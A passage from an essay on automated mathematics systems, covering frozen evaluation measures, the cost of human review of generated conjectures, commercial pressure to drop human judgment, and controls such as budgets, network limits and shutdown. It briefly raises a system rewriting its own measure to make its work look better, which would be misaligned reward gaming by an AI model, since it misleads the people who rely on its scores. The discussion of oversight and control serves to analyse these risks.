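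Freezing the measure prevents the system from rewriting it to make its own work look better. But a frozen measure can still have loopholes and go out of date. Lenat's rules worked better for the simple mathematics AM started with than for the areas it reached later. Gangloff suggests keeping new definitions provisionally and judging them by how people use them, so the scores have to change as evidence comes in.

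Some of the best evidence of a research direction's value also takes decades to arrive, so no system could use it within a 60-minute run. In a comment on Peter Woit's blog post *Will Machines Have Good Mathematical Taste?*, the mathematician Peter Shor writes that a theorem from one field sometimes turns out to be exactly the tool another field needs, and that this is almost the only sure sign that the research was worthwhile. The post also quotes John von Neumann's 1947 warning that mathematics guided only by its own sense of beauty may develop "along the line of least resistance" and split into insignificant branches. A system rewarded for satisfying its own measure seems especially exposed to this risk.

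### The pressure to leave people out

People can compensate for a poor measure by choosing from the output, as Fajtlowicz did. The output could still steer them, as Bob feared an oracle that suggests theorems would, but a bad score would not determine what mathematicians work on.

Having a mathematician judge every conjecture is also slow. If a system makes 1,000 conjectures a day and each takes 20 minutes to judge, judging a day's output takes 333 hours. Judging only the ten with the highest scores takes a little over three hours, but no one reads the other 990, which are rejected on their scores alone. Gangloff expects selection to become the bottleneck as generating ideas gets easier. A company that waits for a person's approval before every round will fall behind one that relies on the scores, and if good problems are becoming scarce, as Tao argues, the rewards for going faster will grow.

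Limiting the system takes much less of people's time than judging its taste in conjectures. Someone who has never read one of its conjectures can set a monthly budget, refuse it access to other computers and switch it off. A company could stop reading most of the output and still limit the work. The risk is that the company will keep raising the budget when the results are good, as OpenAI added agents to the Navier–Stokes search when a proof began to look likely. That search ended with a proof, but a search for interesting conjectures has no set endpoint, so the company would keep finding reasons to spend more.
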